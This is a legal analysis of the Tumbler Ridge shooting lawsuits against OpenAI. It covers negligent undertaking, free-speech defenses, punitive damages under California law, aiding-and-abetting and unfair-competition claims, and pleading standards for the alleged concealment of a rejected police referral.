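A claim of negligent undertaking would avoid the comparison with therapists. It rests on the rule that someone who chooses to provide a service that protects other people must do it with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to start. For example, a driver doesn't have to direct traffic around an accident, but may be liable for carelessly waving another car into a collision.

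OpenAI had set up an alert channel, trained reviewers and written criteria for calling the police. The plaintiffs can argue that by doing so it took on the job of spotting dangerous users and had to do it competently. This argument fits the June 2025 decision better than the therapist argument does, because it concerns the reviewers' work rather than what the shooter thought ChatGPT was.

Besides carelessness, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI increased the danger, took over a duty that somebody else owed to the victims, or led someone to rely on its review. The RCMP and the people of Tumbler Ridge did not know the review existed, so they can't have relied on it. OpenAI had not taken over the RCMP's duties. And the shooter would have been at least as dangerous if nobody at the company had looked at the account.

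Plaintiffs might argue that closing the account increased the danger, because it pushed the shooter to an account that nobody was watching and let her know that OpenAI had noticed her. This is possible, but they would need evidence that closing it made her harder to detect or more determined. OpenAI can also argue that a broad liability rule would punish companies for checking for violent users, since a competitor that never checked would have assumed no duty and so would not face this claim.

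The plaintiffs may do better by arguing that ChatGPT itself helped create the danger. The usual rule that people need not protect strangers is much weaker when a defendant made an attack more likely. This argument depends on ChatGPT's replies, and it would connect the failure-to-warn claim to the product-defect claim.

### The free-speech argument

OpenAI's November motion also relies on the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. McIntyre reports that the company wants chatbot conversations to receive the same protection as books and video games. The US Supreme Court extended that protection to video games in 2011, when it struck down a California law against selling violent games to children.

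The Ninth Circuit has also protected a publisher from liability for dangerous advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. The court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a defective product. OpenAI can argue that harmful words from a chatbot should receive the same treatment, and that fear of lawsuits would make AI companies suppress useful information.

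The best reply is that ChatGPT answers one person's questions, while a book is the same for every reader. American courts have also allowed claims over words that directly help a criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let a murder victim's family sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had accepted, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended to help murderers, whereas OpenAI has no such intent. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

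The First Amendment is a much weaker defense against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. That claim concerns what employees failed to do after reading the user's messages, regardless of what ChatGPT wrote back. OpenAI might argue that a duty to report would force it to speak, but American law already requires technology companies to report child exploitation and banks to report suspicious payments.

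OpenAI has used similar defences against a widow suing over the attack at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the company can't use the First Amendment as a defence. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about the Tumbler Ridge attack, because its staff read the user's messages eight months earlier.

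In a less redacted version of its November motion, made public on 7 December, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It also disputes the claim that an update in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent material. OpenAI says that after several safety responses she complained about the new model, said she would switch to other AI tools, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

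These figures could help OpenAI a lot at trial, especially if the shooter did most of her later planning elsewhere, but they should matter less now. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss may read documents that the plaintiffs quote, but the Ninth Circuit has warned against letting defendants use them to dispute the facts in a complaint. The refusals may also help the plaintiffs. If many came from the second account, OpenAI's software repeatedly recognized dangerous requests without anyone at the company noticing that a user it had banned for violence was back.

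### Punitive damages

The concealment allegation matters most for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate victims and can be much larger than ordinary damages. California allows them for malice, oppression or fraud, which a plaintiff must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil test of whether something is more likely than not.

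Under section 3294 of the Civil Code, malice includes "despicable" conduct with "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others", even without a wish to hurt anyone. Oppression means subjecting someone to cruel hardship in conscious disregard of their rights, and fraud means intentional deception meant to cause a loss or injury.

This makes the comparison with the Ford Pinto legally relevant. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages for a boy who was severely burned in a Pinto. It held that a company can act with malice by knowingly exposing the public to danger for the sake of profit. The jury had awarded $125 million, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

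An executive who believed the shooter was likely to kill and kept quiet to protect a share price would have acted with malice, but one who honestly judged her harmless would not have, even if the judgement was careless. A jury could also find conscious disregard if an executive recognized a serious danger and ignored it because referrals took up staff time, even with no plan to hide numbers from the public. The plaintiffs therefore need strong evidence of what the decision-makers believed about the danger. Evidence that they feared publicity would help mainly by explaining why people who understood the danger did nothing.

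It also matters who those people were. A company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or "managing agent" was personally at fault, or knowingly authorized or ratified what the employee did. A managing agent is someone with enough authority to shape company policy. This is probably why the September complaints allege that Altman "ratified" the decision. If a mid-level manager rejected the referral and nobody more senior knew, OpenAI might have to pay compensation but no punitive damages.

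The same question affects Altman's personal liability. A chief executive is not liable for everything a company's employees do, so the plaintiffs must show that he took part in the wrongdoing or authorized it. He could be dismissed from the cases even if OpenAI had to stand trial.

California does not generally allow relatives to collect punitive damages for a wrongful death, but the dead person's estate can seek them in a separate claim. Survivors such as Gebala can seek them directly.

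### Aiding and abetting, and deception

To prove aiding and abetting, plaintiffs usually have to show that a defendant actually knew of a specific wrong and gave it substantial assistance or encouragement. Failing to stop someone is not normally enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their services. That case concerned a federal terrorism law, so it doesn't bind courts applying California law, but OpenAI can cite its reasoning.

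OpenAI's staff read messages on the first account, but ChatGPT reportedly gave its most damaging advice on the second, which staff seem not to have seen. To show that OpenAI knew about the second account before the attack, the plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that information in its computers counted as the company's knowledge, or find an employee who had seen the account. A motive for staying silent would not solve this problem, because wanting to avoid bad publicity is different from helping a murderer.

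California's Unfair Competition Law covers the other half of the concealment allegation, that OpenAI misled the public about bans and safeguards. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". "Fraudulent" is broader here than in ordinary fraud cases, because a false statement can qualify if it is likely to deceive reasonable members of the public, even if the company did not intend to. Knowledge matters more when the complaint is about an omission, since a company can't disclose a fact it does not know.

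That makes deception easier to prove, but the plaintiffs also have to show that they lost money or property because of it. People who paid for ChatGPT after reading a misleading safety claim could show this more easily than bereaved families in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's statements about the ban also came too late to have caused the families' losses. Private plaintiffs can't win ordinary damages under this law, only the return of money and a court order, and the order may be more valuable to the families.

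### Whether the concealment allegation is detailed enough

To survive a motion to dismiss, a plaintiff must allege facts that make the claim plausible. Conclusions without supporting facts, such as a statement that a defendant "acted maliciously," don't count.

*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) shows how this test can defeat an allegation about motive. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man whom American authorities detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, alleged that the attorney general and the director of the FBI had approved harsh detention policies because of detainees' race, religion or national origin. The US Supreme Court ruled that he had not alleged enough, because the more likely motive was to hold people with possible links to the attacks until officials could clear them.

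OpenAI can make the same kind of argument. A company that gets many ambiguous threats has an obvious innocent reason to report only the most urgent ones. OpenAI described a rule like this in August 2025, before the attack. The plaintiffs' allegations about the listing and Altman's position show that leaders could have had a bad motive, but not that they acted on it.

The plaintiffs' complaint is stronger than Iqbal's in one way, because it alleges that trained reviewers read this user's messages and recommended calling the police. The Ninth Circuit held in *Starr v. Baca* (2011) that when both sides offer plausible explanations, a complaint can be dismissed only if the defendant's is convincing enough to make the plaintiff's implausible. The court also lets plaintiffs plead facts on information and belief when the defendant holds the evidence. But in a 2013 case it asked for facts tending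 to rule out the innocent explanation.

The public evidence makes it plausible that someone at OpenAI overruled a warning about a dangerous user. It is less certain that they did so to hide the number of similar users, because reports of the complaints do not include a message, remark or witness describing that concern. Corley may not have to decide that question separately, because a motion to dismiss tests whole claims, and the failure-to-warn claim can survive or fail without it.

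Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires plaintiffs to allege fraud in more detail than most other claims. Judges usually take this to mean that plaintiffs must specify who said what, when, where and why it was misleading. Plaintiffs may describe intent more generally, but the description must still be plausible. The allegations about OpenAI's public statements largely meet this test, since O'Leary's letter has an author, a date and exact words.

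The June 2025 decision is harder to plead as fraud, because the lawyers have not identified who made it. Silence is also generally fraudulent only when the law requires disclosure, so this theory depends on whether OpenAI had a duty to disclose.

In June 2026 a federal judge in California applied the plausibility test to dismiss a trade-secrets suit against OpenAI by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025), a running record of the case, shows that xAI had already revised its complaint once and was not allowed to revise it again. Judges are usually more lenient with a first complaint, so the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would probably get at least one chance to add detail.

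News reports up to 8 December mentioned no ruling on the request to move the cases or on the November motion, and no hearing date for either. If Corley dismissed the fraud and punitive claims but let the failure-to-warn claim continue in California, the plaintiffs could still ask for the reviewers' recommendations and the reasons managers gave for refusing them. Those records would bear on whether OpenAI was careless. If they also showed that somebody had worried about publicity, the plaintiffs could ask to restore the dismissed claims.
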